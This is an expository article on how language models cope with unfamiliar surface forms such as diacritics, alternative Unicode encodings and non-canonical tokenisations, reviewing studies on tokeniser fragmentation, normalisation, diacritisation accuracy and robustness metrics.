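# How language models handle text unlike anything in their pre-training data

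## The question and the concepts it depends on

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, most of which comes from the web. Developers first filter this text, rewrite parts of it and run it through a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into the units (tokens) a model processes. Users later type things that this preparation removed or never produced, such as accents that a cleaning script had deleted, or a letter stored in an unusual encoding. *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs* (Gorman and Pinter, 2024) examines this problem for diacritics, the accents and other marks that writers add to letters. It reports that models do not seem to cope with diacritics without training on them, despite their impressive record on other tasks.

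They argue from case reports in several languages, and some later experiments provide evidence against their view. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that models often still perform well when familiar text is split into token sequences that never appeared in training. However, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that such splits disrupt models more easily in languages that the tokeniser cuts into many pieces. These results can all be true, because never having encountered a character is a different problem for a model from never having encountered a familiar word split in an unfamiliar place.

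### Pre-training and what follows it

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which only continues text. If it receives a question, it may answer or produce five more questions, since both are plausible continuations. To get answers from base models, Zheng and colleagues put each request into a template with the words "Question" and "Answer", so that an answer was the natural continuation.

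An instruction-tuned model is a base model with further training, usually on pairs of requests and good responses. If a base model continues a misspelt passage with more misspellings, it is doing what pre-training rewarded, so the poor output is weak evidence that it failed to extract the meaning. An instruction-tuned model, by contrast, has learned to respond to a request even when the request is badly written.

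Researchers also distinguish between zero-shot and few-shot use of a model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few solved examples, with the model's weights left unchanged. For instance, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, placed ten solved questions before the one they wanted answered. Solved examples can show an odd spelling or encoding together with its meaning. So when a model fails zero-shot but succeeds few-shot, it may have been able to interpret the text all along, or it may have learned the convention from the prompt. Accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which.

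### Tokenisation and byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method from 1994 that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to words. The algorithm starts with a vocabulary of single characters and represents each word in a training corpus as a sequence of characters followed by an end-of-word mark. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and adds that symbol to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until it reaches the number of merges the designer has chosen, so the size of the final vocabulary is the number of initial characters plus the number of merges.

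Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a corpus of four words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. The algorithm joins *r* to the end-of-word mark, then *l* to *o*, then *lo* to *w*, then *e* to the word-final *r*. To tokenise *lower*, which is not in the corpus, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the four merges in the order it learned them, producing *low* followed by *er*. It can represent any word made of known characters this way, which is why the method displaced whole-word vocabularies.

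Two later refinements affect what a model can encounter. Many tokenisers, beginning with that of OpenAI's GPT-2, start from bytes instead of characters. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one byte for an unaccented English letter and two to four for most other characters. Most tokenisers also split the text at spaces and some other boundaries before any merging begins. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, point out that "New York" therefore cannot become a single token in most models, however common it is. They add that the vocabulary reflects the tokeniser's own training text, so a tokeniser trained on web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a token for "teh" than one trained on edited prose.

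Tokenisers keep frequent strings whole and split rare ones into pieces. The usual measure of this splitting is fragmentation, the number of tokens per word. Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, found that the tokeniser of TinyLlama, a small open model, uses an average of 1.34 tokens per word in Latin script and 22.60 per word in Kannada, a language of southern India.

A tokeniser of this kind is deterministic, so it turns a given text into the same tokens every time. Researchers call that sequence the canonical tokenisation. Other sequences from the same vocabulary can spell the same text, and these are non-canonical. Take a vocabulary of six tokens, {*c*, *a*, *t*, *ca*, *at*, *cat*}. The word *cat* then has four tokenisations:

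- *cat*
- *ca* + *t*
- *c* + *at*
- *c* + *a* + *t*

Suppose the tokeniser learned to join *a* and *t* first, and then *c* and *at*. It will always encode the word "cat" as the single token *cat*. The other three sequences (*c* + *at*, *ca* + *t* and *c* + *a* + *t*) will never represent that word in training, even though all their tokens are in the vocabulary.

Steger and colleagues define canonical and non-canonical tokenisations formally. Let τ be the function that encodes a text *x* as tokens and κ the function that joins tokens back into text, with κ(τ(*x*)) = *x*. Many token sequences can decode to the same text, but τ produces only one of them, the canonical tokenisation τ(*x*). Any other sequence *v* for which κ(*v*) = *x* is non-canonical.

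A word of *n* letters has *n* − 1 gaps between letters, and a tokeniser can cut or not cut at each, which gives at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenisations. *Cat* reaches its maximum of 2² = 4 because the toy vocabulary contains every substring, which real vocabularies do not. Steger and colleagues give the example of *revolution* with a vocabulary of the single letters plus *re*, *ol*, *ution* and *revolution*. The word can be a single token, or it can be split, with *re*, *ol* and *ution* each written either as one token or as single letters. That gives 1 + 2 × 2 × 2 = 9 tokenisations, compared with a maximum of 512. The number still grows exponentially with the length of the text, as Zheng and colleagues note, because the choices multiply from word to word. A text of ten words with four tokenisations each has 4¹⁰, or just over a million, possible tokenisations, and standard training uses one.

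### One letter, two encodings

Unicode is a standard that assigns every character a number called a code point. It often allows the same letter to be stored in more than one way. The letter é can be a single code point, U+00E9, which UTF-8 stores as the bytes C3 A9. It can also be a plain *e* (U+0065) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301), which UTF-8 stores as 65 CC 81. Gorman and Pinter observe that the two look identical on a screen, but an ordinary string comparison treats them as different.

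Normalisation means rewriting text into a standard form, for example by lowercasing it or removing its accents. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four normal forms for choosing among equivalent encodings, based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as the two encodings of é, represent the same character and should always look and behave alike. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that may differ in appearance, such as a superscript digit and an ordinary one. NFC combines letters and marks into single code points where it can, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace characters with their compatibility equivalents.

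| Text | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é, in either encoding | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| the ligature ﬁ (U+FB01) | ﬁ | ﬁ | f i | f i |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 | 25 |

In the last row, the K forms have turned two to the fifth power into twenty-five, which is why the Consortium warns against applying them blindly. NFC and NFD don't lose this kind of information. The Unicode Consortium's separate guidance, *Normalization*, recommends NFC for general text and describes text that isn't in NFC as rare. The web pages used to train a model will therefore contain the one-code-point é far more often than the two-code-point é, even if nobody cleaned them.

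Some developers also strip diacritics. The common method, which Gorman and Pinter find in Hugging Face's widely used tokenisers library, converts text to NFD and then deletes every character that Unicode classes as a non-spacing mark. This turns é into e but leaves the Polish ł unchanged, because Unicode does not treat its stroke as a separate mark.

What the model receives depends on whether developers apply these steps to the training corpus, to users' text, or to both. If the same normaliser runs on both, the two-code-point é never reaches the model, so the model has nothing unfamiliar to handle. Stripping accents from both also avoids unfamiliar input, but the model loses the information the accents carried. If developers clean only the corpus, the accents in users' text reach the model as something new. A wrong answer about an accented word could result from stripping accents in both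 places or from cleaning only the corpus.

### Characters missing from the vocabulary

A tokeniser that starts from characters needs a way to handle characters outside its vocabulary. The default, according to *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023), is to replace the word containing the character with a special "unknown" token. The alternative, byte fallback, adds all 256 byte values to the vocabulary so that the tokeniser can represent a missing character by its bytes. Designers who use byte fallback often leave out the rarest characters on purpose. The GPT-SW3 tokeniser's vocabulary was set to cover 99.99% of the characters in its training text, and *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) gives about 99.95% as the usual setting for the family of tokenisers that includes those of Google's Gemma and Meta's early Llama models. Tokenisers that start from bytes need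 neither method, since every character is already a sequence of known symbols.

Pramod's measurements on Odia, a language of eastern India with its own script, show how differently the two designs fail. Neither mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, nor TinyLlama has any Odia characters in its vocabulary. With mBERT's tokeniser, 87.9% of the tokens for Odia sentences are unknown tokens. TinyLlama's produces no unknown tokens, but 93.6% of its output is raw bytes. mBERT averages only 1.10 tokens per word, against 18.02 for TinyLlama, because its tokeniser replaces nearly every word with the same unknown token, and no later step can recover the original word.

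Byte fallback preserves the information in a text but uses more tokens to represent it. TinyLlama also receives Kannada almost entirely as bytes, so a window of 2,048 tokens holds 91 words, compared with 1,528 words in Latin script. Pramod examined tokenisers and did not test the models on any task, so these figures don't show how well a model would answer.

### Four kinds of absence

Researchers call text "out-of-distribution" when it is unlike the training data, but the term is vague unless they specify how the text differs. Four kinds of difference recur in research on surface form, which is the exact characters of a text as distinct from its meaning.

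A tokeniser's vocabulary may lack a character. The tokeniser of T5, an earlier Google model, cannot represent curly braces, and Altıntaş and colleagues give this as the reason T5 is poorly suited to many programming languages. The rest of the model cannot compensate for a symbol it never receives. With byte fallback, the tokeniser encodes the missing character as bytes, and whether the model can use it depends on what it learned about those bytes.

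A familiar character may appear in an encoding that is absent from the pre-training data. A model that has processed millions of é's encoded as the bytes C3 A9 may have processed few or none encoded as 65 CC 81. The two look the same to a reader, so this kind of failure is hard to notice.

A token sequence can be absent from the training data even when the text is familiar, as when an experimenter feeds a model *c* + *at* instead of *cat*. That sequence is almost certainly absent, because the tokeniser that prepared the training data is deterministic and would not have split the word there. Ordinary users cannot produce such a sequence by typing, because the tokeniser converts whatever they type into canonical tokens. A typo changes the text itself, and the tokeniser then produces the canonical tokens of the misspelt word. Spelling and segmentation therefore change together, so an experiment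 with typos cannot show which change harmed the model's performance.

Finally, a style or task may be absent from the training data even when all its characters and tokens are common. Pinyin, the romanisation of Chinese, uses Latin letters and is part of daily communication, yet Altıntaş and colleagues describe it as rarely found in training data. A request to spell a sentence backwards is also unusual, though its characters are ordinary, and the difficulty lies in the task.

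One input can belong to several of these groups, as Hebrew text with vowel signs shows. The tokenizer's vocabulary may lack the signs. Even if it includes them, the tokenizer may split the marked words into sequences that were rare in the model's training data. Text with vowel signs is also a distinct style, used mostly in teaching and religious material.

### Removed text and rare text

A model may handle Hebrew vowel signs badly because a cleaning script deleted them from its corpus, or because hardly anyone writes them and the corpus contained few. The remedy is to stop deleting them in the first case and to find more text that contains them in the second.

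In modern pre-training, a token can be rare and still occur hundreds of millions of times. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models see the bytes that stand in for characters missing from the tokeniser's vocabulary. They ran 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages through the tokeniser of Qwen3.8, Alibaba's recent open model. Under plausible mixtures of training text, these bytes made up 0.15% to 0.27% of all tokens. Their share ranged from 0.003% in Russian to 45% in Amharic, with Chinese at 0.44%. In 36 trillion tokens, the amount of training text reported for the earlier Qwen3, the median byte of this kind would have occurred about 680 million times.

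In the second half of their study, Zhang and colleagues checked this in four models. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, which starts at random values and changes during training. In all four models, exactly 13 of the 256 byte values still had embeddings of their initial length, and those 13 are the values that valid UTF-8 can never contain. The bytes that are used for non-English characters had embeddings typical of frequent tokens. So the embeddings in these models differed visibly between impossible and infrequent input, and it would be wrong to assume that byte fallback gives a model symbols it has never trained on.

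The inference holds only for single bytes, however. The same few dozen byte values encode many thousands of characters, so a model can have plenty of practice with each byte and almost none with a particular character. The counts also rest on assumed mixtures of languages, since Alibaba has not published its corpus. More generally, Gorman and Pinter remark that even for a well-documented model it is often difficult to find out which preprocessing steps its developers applied. Reports that a model "never saw" a certain accent are usually based on indirect signs, whereas the absence of a non-canonical token sequence follows from how the tokeniser works.

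### Measuring the damage

Most experiments in this field start with questions a model can answer, apply a perturbation (a deliberate change that should leave the right answer the same) and compare accuracy before and after. The relative drop is the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy on the clean input. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) calls this the "performance drop rate". Zheng and colleagues report retention, which is the accuracy under the perturbation as a percentage of the clean accuracy. Relative drop and retention always add up to 100%. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the relative drop is 20/80, or 25%, and retention is 75%.

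Guessing distorts both numbers. On questions with four options, a model that has understood nothing still scores about 25%. The usual correction rescales accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to select training data, calls the result centred accuracy, and *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding the arts, calls it chance-adjusted accuracy. With four options, 80% becomes 0.733 and 60% becomes 0.467, so the adjusted score falls by 36%. Dividing the 20 lost points by the 55 points that the model originally had above chance gives the same figure.

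The correction can change which of two models looks more robust. If a second, weaker model falls from 40% to 30% on the same questions, its relative drop is again 25%, so by that measure the two are equally robust. But the weaker model had only 15 points above chance and lost 10 of them, or 67%. The problem is worse on questions with two options, where a model that drops from 80% to 50% has lost all its accuracy above chance but still retains 62.5% of its original score. On questions that call for a freely written answer, where guesses are almost never right, the same total loss would leave retention near zero. Averages that mix the two formats also have this problem.

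This problem also occurs in published results. On Winogrande, a benchmark of two-option questions, Zheng and colleagues record 46.0% for one instruction-tuned Qwen model with canonical tokens and 41.4% with randomly chosen ones. The model retained 90% of its accuracy, but that accuracy was no better than chance to begin with. Correcting for chance does not help here because the model had no above-chance ability to lose, so it is sensible to leave the benchmark out. The correction also assumes that a model which cannot understand the question picks among the options at random. If some options are obviously implausible, the true chance level on four-option questions is higher than 25%.

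Any measure based on accuracy can miss changes that cancel out. If a perturbation makes a model get ten questions wrong that it used to get right, and ten right that it used to get wrong, twenty answers have changed, but accuracy stays the same and the relative drop is zero. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* therefore relies mainly on consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs stay the same across versions of a question, and uses the relative drop as a supplement. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores perfectly on consistency.

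## Case reports: characters that preprocessing removes

In what they call an opinion piece, Gorman and Pinter recommend that developers convert all their text to one Unicode normal form and, in most cases, leave diacritics in place. Their evidence is a few sentences, a few systems and some findings by other researchers. In some of these cases a cleaning step removed a character, while in others the character was merely rare or the input lacked an expected accent.

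### Token counts

Gorman and Pinter counted the tokens that three tokenisers produced for one sentence each in Spanish, Arabic and Hebrew, first with diacritics and then without.

| Sentence | LLaMA | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63 / 62 | 61 / 60 | 57 / 56 |
| Arabic | 62 / 28 | 47 / 12 | 77 / 26 |
| Hebrew | 98 / 42 | 58 / 20 | 42 / 17 |

Accents add one token to the Spanish sentence, but the marked Arabic and Hebrew sentences need two to four times as many tokens as the plain ones. Much of this difference comes from the writing systems. The Spanish á is a common character with its own code point, whereas Hebrew and Arabic vowel signs are separate characters that follow their letter. A fully marked word therefore has nearly twice as many characters as a plain one, and the tokenisers often cut between a letter and its mark. mBERT's count of 12 tokens, the lowest in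 the table, is misleading because its tokeniser replaced three of the nine Arabic words with an "unknown" token.

The Arabic sample is a verse of the Qur'an, and the Hebrew one is about a zebra taking off its pyjamas. Both include diacritics, which Arabic and Hebrew writers normally leave out. For *Arabic Diacritics in the Wild*, Elgamal, Obeid and colleagues (2024) collected Arabic text from six genres to see where diacritics occur. In that collection, 82.6% of the words in children's books have at least one diacritic, compared with 53.8% in poetry, 5.6% in novels and 1.3% in news.

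A larger count shows the same pattern as the three sentences. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) measured the tokenisers of nine models on three versions of Arabic text: one with no diacritics, one with the diacritics the writers had used, and one with full diacritics. It also counted how many vocabulary items contain a diacritic. Six of the nine models are shown here.

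| Tokeniser | Arabic items in vocabulary | Items with a diacritic | Tokens per word: no marks | Writers' marks | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 36,797 | 954 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1,176 | 77 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2,127 | 92 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 | 2,174 | 83 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Aya Expanse | 2,054 | 13 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| Jais 2 | 9,390 | 5 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

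ALLaM and Jais 2 are both designed for Arabic and encode words without diacritics compactly. On text with full diacritics, however, Jais 2 has the worst fragmentation of the nine models. Its vocabulary lacks entries for most diacritics, so the tokeniser encodes a single mark as several bytes.

These counts don't establish that a model misreads marked text.

### One word in two encodings

Gorman and Pinter changed a single step and measured the result in only one case. The Hindi Dependency Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammar, contained words such as the one for "flood" in two encodings. Some entries stored the dot below one letter as part of the letter, and others stored it as a separate character. Gorman and Pinter trained an existing parser, UDPipe, on the treebank and obtained a labelled attachment score of 87.09, which is the percentage of words for which the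 parser finds both the right grammatical head and the right relation to it. They then normalised the training and test data to NFKC, kept all other settings the same, and obtained 87.38.

The gain of 0.29 points amounts to 2.25% fewer parser errors and takes almost no effort. But UDPipe is a small parser trained on one treebank, so it has little chance to learn that two encodings represent the same word. A model trained on trillions of tokens may have had both in its training data. The maintainers have since corrected the treebank.

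An Arabic letter can have two marks, and their order can vary. For example, a vowel sign can accompany the shadda, a mark that doubles a consonant. Gorman and Pinter found the Arabic word for "number" with the vowel sign first in one professional corpus and the shadda first in another, though the two look identical on a screen. Elgamal and colleagues also found both orders in real text, and they class the vowel-first order as a spelling error because the doubling belongs to the consonant. Unicode's canonical order puts the vowel first, so normalisation produces the order they class as an error. Text that follows the spelling rule then differs from a normalised corpus unless the same normaliser also runs on the input.

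### Missing characters and stray accents

The clearest example of a missing character comes from a 2024 study of transliteration in twelve South Asian languages by Kirov and colleagues, which Gorman and Pinter summarise. Malayalam and Telugu use an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner, and Marathi and Sinhala use the zero-width joiner. Both keep neighbouring consonants from merging into the wrong combined shape. Neither is in the vocabulary of mT5, a multilingual model from Google. Anyone can confirm this by checking the vocabulary, but the reason is less certain. Gorman and Pinter presume that an overly broad cleaning script removed the joiners from the training text, but a vocabulary designed to leave out the rarest characters could also lack them.

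The training text for GreekBERT, a model for modern Greek, contains no accents because its developers stripped all diacritics. Greek accents mark stress, which can distinguish words. For example, νόμος means "law" and νομός means "county". GreekBERT performs poorly at analysing the grammatical form of words, "perhaps as a result", according to Gorman and Pinter, who don't compare it with a GreekBERT trained on accented text. If users' text is stripped in the same way, the trouble comes from losing the distinction between such words, not from unfamiliar accents.

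BioMistral, a medical model, fits the argument less well. When a researcher asked it to define medical terms in Romanian, it did better if the terms lacked diacritics, which is how Romanians often type. Yet before the definition, it tended to repeat the term in brackets with the diacritics restored. Since it could supply the correct marks, its difficulty with marked terms cannot come from a complete absence of marks in its training data.

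In a preliminary survey, Gorman and Pinter also tested translation into Hebrew with MarianNMT, an open translation system. Russian writers rarely mark stress, but dictionaries and textbooks do. The system translated the Russian verb *падают* ("fall") correctly without a stress mark, but as "grow" with one. With the related verb *опали* ("fell"), it translated only the marked form correctly. In Spanish, leaving the accent off *burlándose* ("mocking") made the system choose a masculine form in Hebrew for a feminine subject. MarianNMT's training data keeps Spanish accents, so the unaccented word was the unfamiliar one. These examples suggest that an unexpected extra or missing mark can disrupt a translation, but they don't show how often this happens.

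### Stripped, or rare to begin with

Gorman and Pinter blame preprocessing for models' trouble with diacritics. Some documented pipelines do strip diacritics, including those of GreekBERT and the original "uncased" versions of BERT, the Google model on which GreekBERT was based. Inoue and colleagues say that many Arabic language-processing pipelines also routinely remove them, and cite examples from 2020 and 2021.

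These are mostly older and smaller models. For recent large ones, the vocabularies give a clue to whether diacritics were removed, since byte-pair encoding can only build an item from strings that occurred in the tokeniser's training text. Llama 3.1 has 77 items with Arabic diacritics and GPT-4o has 92, so their tokenisers' training text cannot have been fully stripped. Jais 2 has eight times as many Arabic items as Llama 3.1 but only five with a diacritic, as one would expect if its developers had removed the marks. However, developers may prepare the model's own training text differently from the tokeniser's.

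Elgamal and colleagues collected Arabic text written by ChatGPT and found that 5.3% of its words had diacritics, about four times the share in news. The model sometimes added them without being asked. It must have learned to do this from text with diacritics.

Some developers now deliberately include text with diacritics in pre-training data, as Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) did for the family of Hebrew models described in *Dicta-LM 3.0*. Text can also be normalised without removing diacritics. For *SHAMS*, a benchmark for Levantine Arabic, Sapirstein, Mattar and colleagues (2026) removed invisible control characters and unified the encodings but kept every diacritic.

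Diacritics can also be scarce in text before preprocessing, as they are in Arabic news. *Automatic Diacritic Restoration for Yorùbá Text* (2026) describes a similar case in Yorùbá, a Nigerian language with over 50 million speakers that uses diacritics for tone and for some vowels and consonants. Much Yorùbá text online lacks them because they are hard to type and some websites and software don't support them.

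Evaluation can also hide the problem. *DictaRashi* (2026), which presents a system for reading a historical Hebrew typeface from images, removed vowel signs and zero-width characters from both the system's output and the correct answer before comparing them. That is reasonable if only the letters matter, but a system could get every vowel sign wrong without lowering its score.

### Reading marked text

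Inoue and colleagues also tested whether models can understand text with diacritics, not just write it. They gave nine models questions from three Arabic benchmarks, again with no marks, the original marks or full marking. The original marks did little harm, and models often did better with them than without. Full marking lowered performance significantly.

Models can handle occasional diacritics, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Gorman and Pinter, but have trouble when every word is marked. The evidence for the first finding is limited because fewer than 2% of words in two of the three benchmarks had marks to begin with, so removing them could not have changed much. In the third, which consists of school exam questions, 19% of words had marks. The fully marked versions came from an automatic system that marks 88.9% of words correctly, so about one word in nine had a wrong mark.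 Since a wrong vowel can turn one Arabic word into another, some of the drop may come from misleading marks rather than unfamiliar ones.

Removing diacritics may also do less harm than Gorman and Pinter suggest. Chen, Adebara and Abdul-Mageed (2024), in *Interplay of Machine Translation, Diacritics, and Diacritization*, studied 55 languages and found that translation quality was similar with or without diacritics. Context probably resolves most of the ambiguity in a full sentence, as it does for people who read Arabic without diacritics. A task that depends on the exact form of a word, such as GreekBERT's grammatical analysis, can rely less on context.

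### Writing the marks

Gorman and Pinter's evidence on how chatbots handle Hebrew is a single passage. On 8 February 2025 they asked ChatGPT to add vowel signs to a news report about an archaeological find, and they highlighted the mistakes. Some signs were wrong, some were missing, and in places the model had changed the letters themselves. They believe a major cause is that preprocessing keeps text with such signs out of models' training data. But most of the words in the sample have no highlighted error, and a model trained without any Hebrew vowel signs could not have placed so many correctly.

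Adding diacritics, or diacritisation, is harder than reading them. Shmidman and colleagues explain that the model must first decide which of several possible words is meant and then, because each mark is a separate token, break that word into letters. They measure the percentage of words marked correctly in Hebrew sentences, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Hebrew words marked correctly |
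|---|---|
| Dicta-LM 3.0 24B | 86.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.2% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.1% |

The Llama model's low score is not due to weak Hebrew in general, since it scored the same as Dicta-LM on questions about Israel and did better at working out what Hebrew pronouns refer to. Dicta-LM's advantage comes at least partly from its training, because its developers included marked text in pre-training and later rewarded the model for each word it marked correctly. Gemma's 60% is harder to explain. The comparison doesn't show whether Google had more marked Hebrew in its training data or made better use of it in later training.

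Newer commercial models do fairly well in Arabic. Sapirstein and colleagues asked three of them to add diacritics to 1,300 Levantine utterances. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 11.6% of the diacritics wrong, GPT-5.5 15.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 18.2%. Three dedicated systems built for standard Arabic got between 24.4% and 27.4% wrong, partly because they added case endings that Levantine speakers don't pronounce. Unlike the dedicated systems, the commercial models received guidelines and worked examples. When a second native speaker redid some of the utterances, the two annotators agreed on 93.2% of letters. A fourth dedicated system, built for Levantine, got only 7.8% wrong, but it had also produced the first draft of many of the reference answers.

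Toyin, Magdy and Aldarmaki, in *Are LLMs Good Text Diacritizers?*, reached a similar conclusion for standard tools. Many of the 12 language models they tested outperformed specialised systems in both Arabic and Yorùbá, although smaller models tended to invent text. *SHAMS* and this study are the strongest evidence that general models can learn diacritics from the data they get.

Results elsewhere are much worse. *Yo-ByT5* (2026) cites a 2025 study of Romanian in which several models scored lower than a program that returned its input unchanged. *TDR* (2026) tested Tagalog, where diacritics distinguish words that are otherwise spelled alike. A Llama model and SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, were asked to mark the ambiguous words in a sentence. They got at most 0.74% of sentences right, even when the scoring ignored all other changes to the sentence. *TDR* concludes that the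 ability is absent without training for the task. However, the prompt had no examples and did not identify the ambiguous words, so the models may also have misunderstood the task.

A model can also infer how a word sounds and still fail to add the correct vowel signs. Melichov, Kolani and Alper (2026), in *ReNikud*, asked models to write the pronunciation of unmarked Hebrew in a phonetic alphabet, which requires inferring the vowels. On recorded sentences transcribed by experts, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 4.6% of words wrong and Claude Fable 5 got 11.7%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.5 and 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The better models therefore recover most of the information that the vowel signs would convey. Choosing the correct signs is still difficult because several now sound the same. Cohen, Gidron and Pinto (2024), in *MenakBERT*, note that even someone who knows how a word is pronounced often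 cannot tell which sign is correct.

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) gives models an artificial grammar and asks them to translate sentences with it. With small grammars, one GPT-5 model's translations into Hebrew without vowel signs exactly matched the correct answer in about 80% to 90% of cases, but its translations into Hebrew with vowel signs never did, at any grammar size. The model may be unable to reproduce the signs reliably. The scoring may also be at fault, because an exact comparison fails when two identical-looking words store their marks in a different order. A uniform score of zero is therefore a reason to check whether the scoring normalised both the model's output and the correct answer.

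Gorman and Pinter also infer that pre-training on unmarked text helps diacritisation surprisingly little, because many of the best dedicated systems start from random weights. *Take the Hint* (Bahar, Di Gangi and colleagues, 2023) supports this. Its Arabic model, trained from scratch with 4.9 million parameters, made errors in 5.6% of words, compared with 5.5% for a pre-trained model with 847 million. The smaller model's error rate rose to 33.2% on news from another source, so the near tie may reflect the benchmark more than the value of pre-training. *Fine-Tashkeel* (Al-Rfooh, Abandah and Al-Rfou, 2023) started from ByT5, a pre-trained byte-level model, and cut word errors by at least 40% compared with earlier systems.

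Cohen and colleagues found something similar in Hebrew. Their pre-trained model processed text one character at a time, and before further training it rarely even tried to add vowel signs to unmarked sentences. After training on a modest collection of marked text, it got 94.1% of words right, compared with 87.2% for an earlier system trained from scratch. Its initial failure was therefore a poor guide to what it could learn from its pre-training.

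### Establishing that something is absent

Showing that a character was absent from pre-training requires searching the training text, which is possible for the few models whose developers publish it, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Infini-gram, a search engine for corpora of trillions of tokens, counts how often a given sequence occurs. OLMoTrace takes text written by an OLMo model and finds the parts that appear word for word in the training data. It can confirm that the data contains a particular phrase with the character, but finding no match is weak evidence that the character is absent, because it may occur in other phrases.

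A count of zero can also be wrong. An index built from tokens can miss an accent inside a longer token, so for a single character it is safer to search the text itself. The search has to cover every encoding of the character and use the cleaned text, since the raw web pages may contain marks that were removed before training. It also has to include data from later training stages. Dicta-LM, for example, was trained on diacritics again after pre-training.

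None of this is possible from outside for a closed model such as GPT-5.5. Researchers can inspect what the model writes and, if the developer has released it, the tokeniser. If the model places Hebrew vowel signs correctly, it has learned from text that contains them. Poor placement is harder to interpret, because the signs may have been stripped from the training text, rare in it, or split into unhelpful tokens, or the prompt may have been poor. Gorman and Pinter's cases rely on documentation, vocabularies and outputs, not on searches of a training corpus.

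A single wrong translation proves that a stray accent can change a model's answer. It doesn't show how often this happens, because researchers report the accents that cause errors and leave out the many that make no difference. To find the cause, researchers need to compare models that differ in only one respect. GreekBERT would need to be compared with an otherwise identical model trained on accented Greek, and mT5 with one that has the joiners in its vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues have since built models that differ only in their tokenisers and measured how much optional diacritics reduce the models' accuracy.

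## Experiments that change the tokens and leave the text alone

Adding vowel signs to a Hebrew sentence introduces new characters, changes where the tokeniser splits the words and increases the number of tokens. If a model then gives a worse answer, the case reports cannot show which change was responsible. Retokenisation changes the token boundaries without changing the characters. An experimenter replaces the canonical tokens of an ordinary prompt with others from the same vocabulary that spell the same text, and gives the model the new sequence directly. The text is identical byte for byte, so a different answer cannot come from different spelling, wording or meaning.

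Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, prefer retokenisation to typos for this reason. Retokenisation also avoids the difficulty of proving that something was absent from training, because a deterministic tokeniser never produces a non-canonical sequence, however large the corpus (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*). However, it usually also gives the model more tokens to process, since most alternative tokenisations are longer than the canonical one.

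### Twenty benchmarks in English

Zheng and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2, each with seven or eight billion parameters. In one condition, they made every character its own token. In the other, they split each canonical token into smaller tokens from the vocabulary, with every possible split equally likely.

To give every tokenisation of a word the same probability, the program chooses each piece in proportion to the number of ways to finish the word after it. With the six-token vocabulary from earlier, the first piece of *cat* can be *c*, *ca* or *cat*. There are two ways to finish after *c* (*at*, or *a* + *t*) and only one after *ca* or *cat*. The program therefore picks *c* half the time and *ca* and *cat* a quarter of the time each, then treats the remaining letters in the same way. Each of the four tokenisations has a probability of one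 quarter.

The 20 benchmarks cover science, common sense, mathematics, trivia and reading. Eleven are multiple-choice and nine require a written answer. The table shows each model's retention.

| Model | Random: multiple-choice | Random: short-answer | Random: all | Characters: multiple-choice | Characters: short-answer | Characters: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 92.4% | 94.6% | 93.4% | 89.2% | 92.7% | 90.8% |
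| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.6% | 90.3% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 71.2% | 75.4% | 73.1% | 59.2% | 65.4% | 62.0% |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 78.8% when every letter was a separate token, while OLMo-2's fell from 73.9% to 38.1%. In Chinese, with one token per character, Qwen lost two to four points on two benchmarks. The models generally lost more accuracy when the retokenised prompt contained more tokens. Zheng and colleagues also note that the models with higher ordinary accuracy kept more of it, and suggest that stronger models are more robust, though three models from three developers are weak evidence for this.

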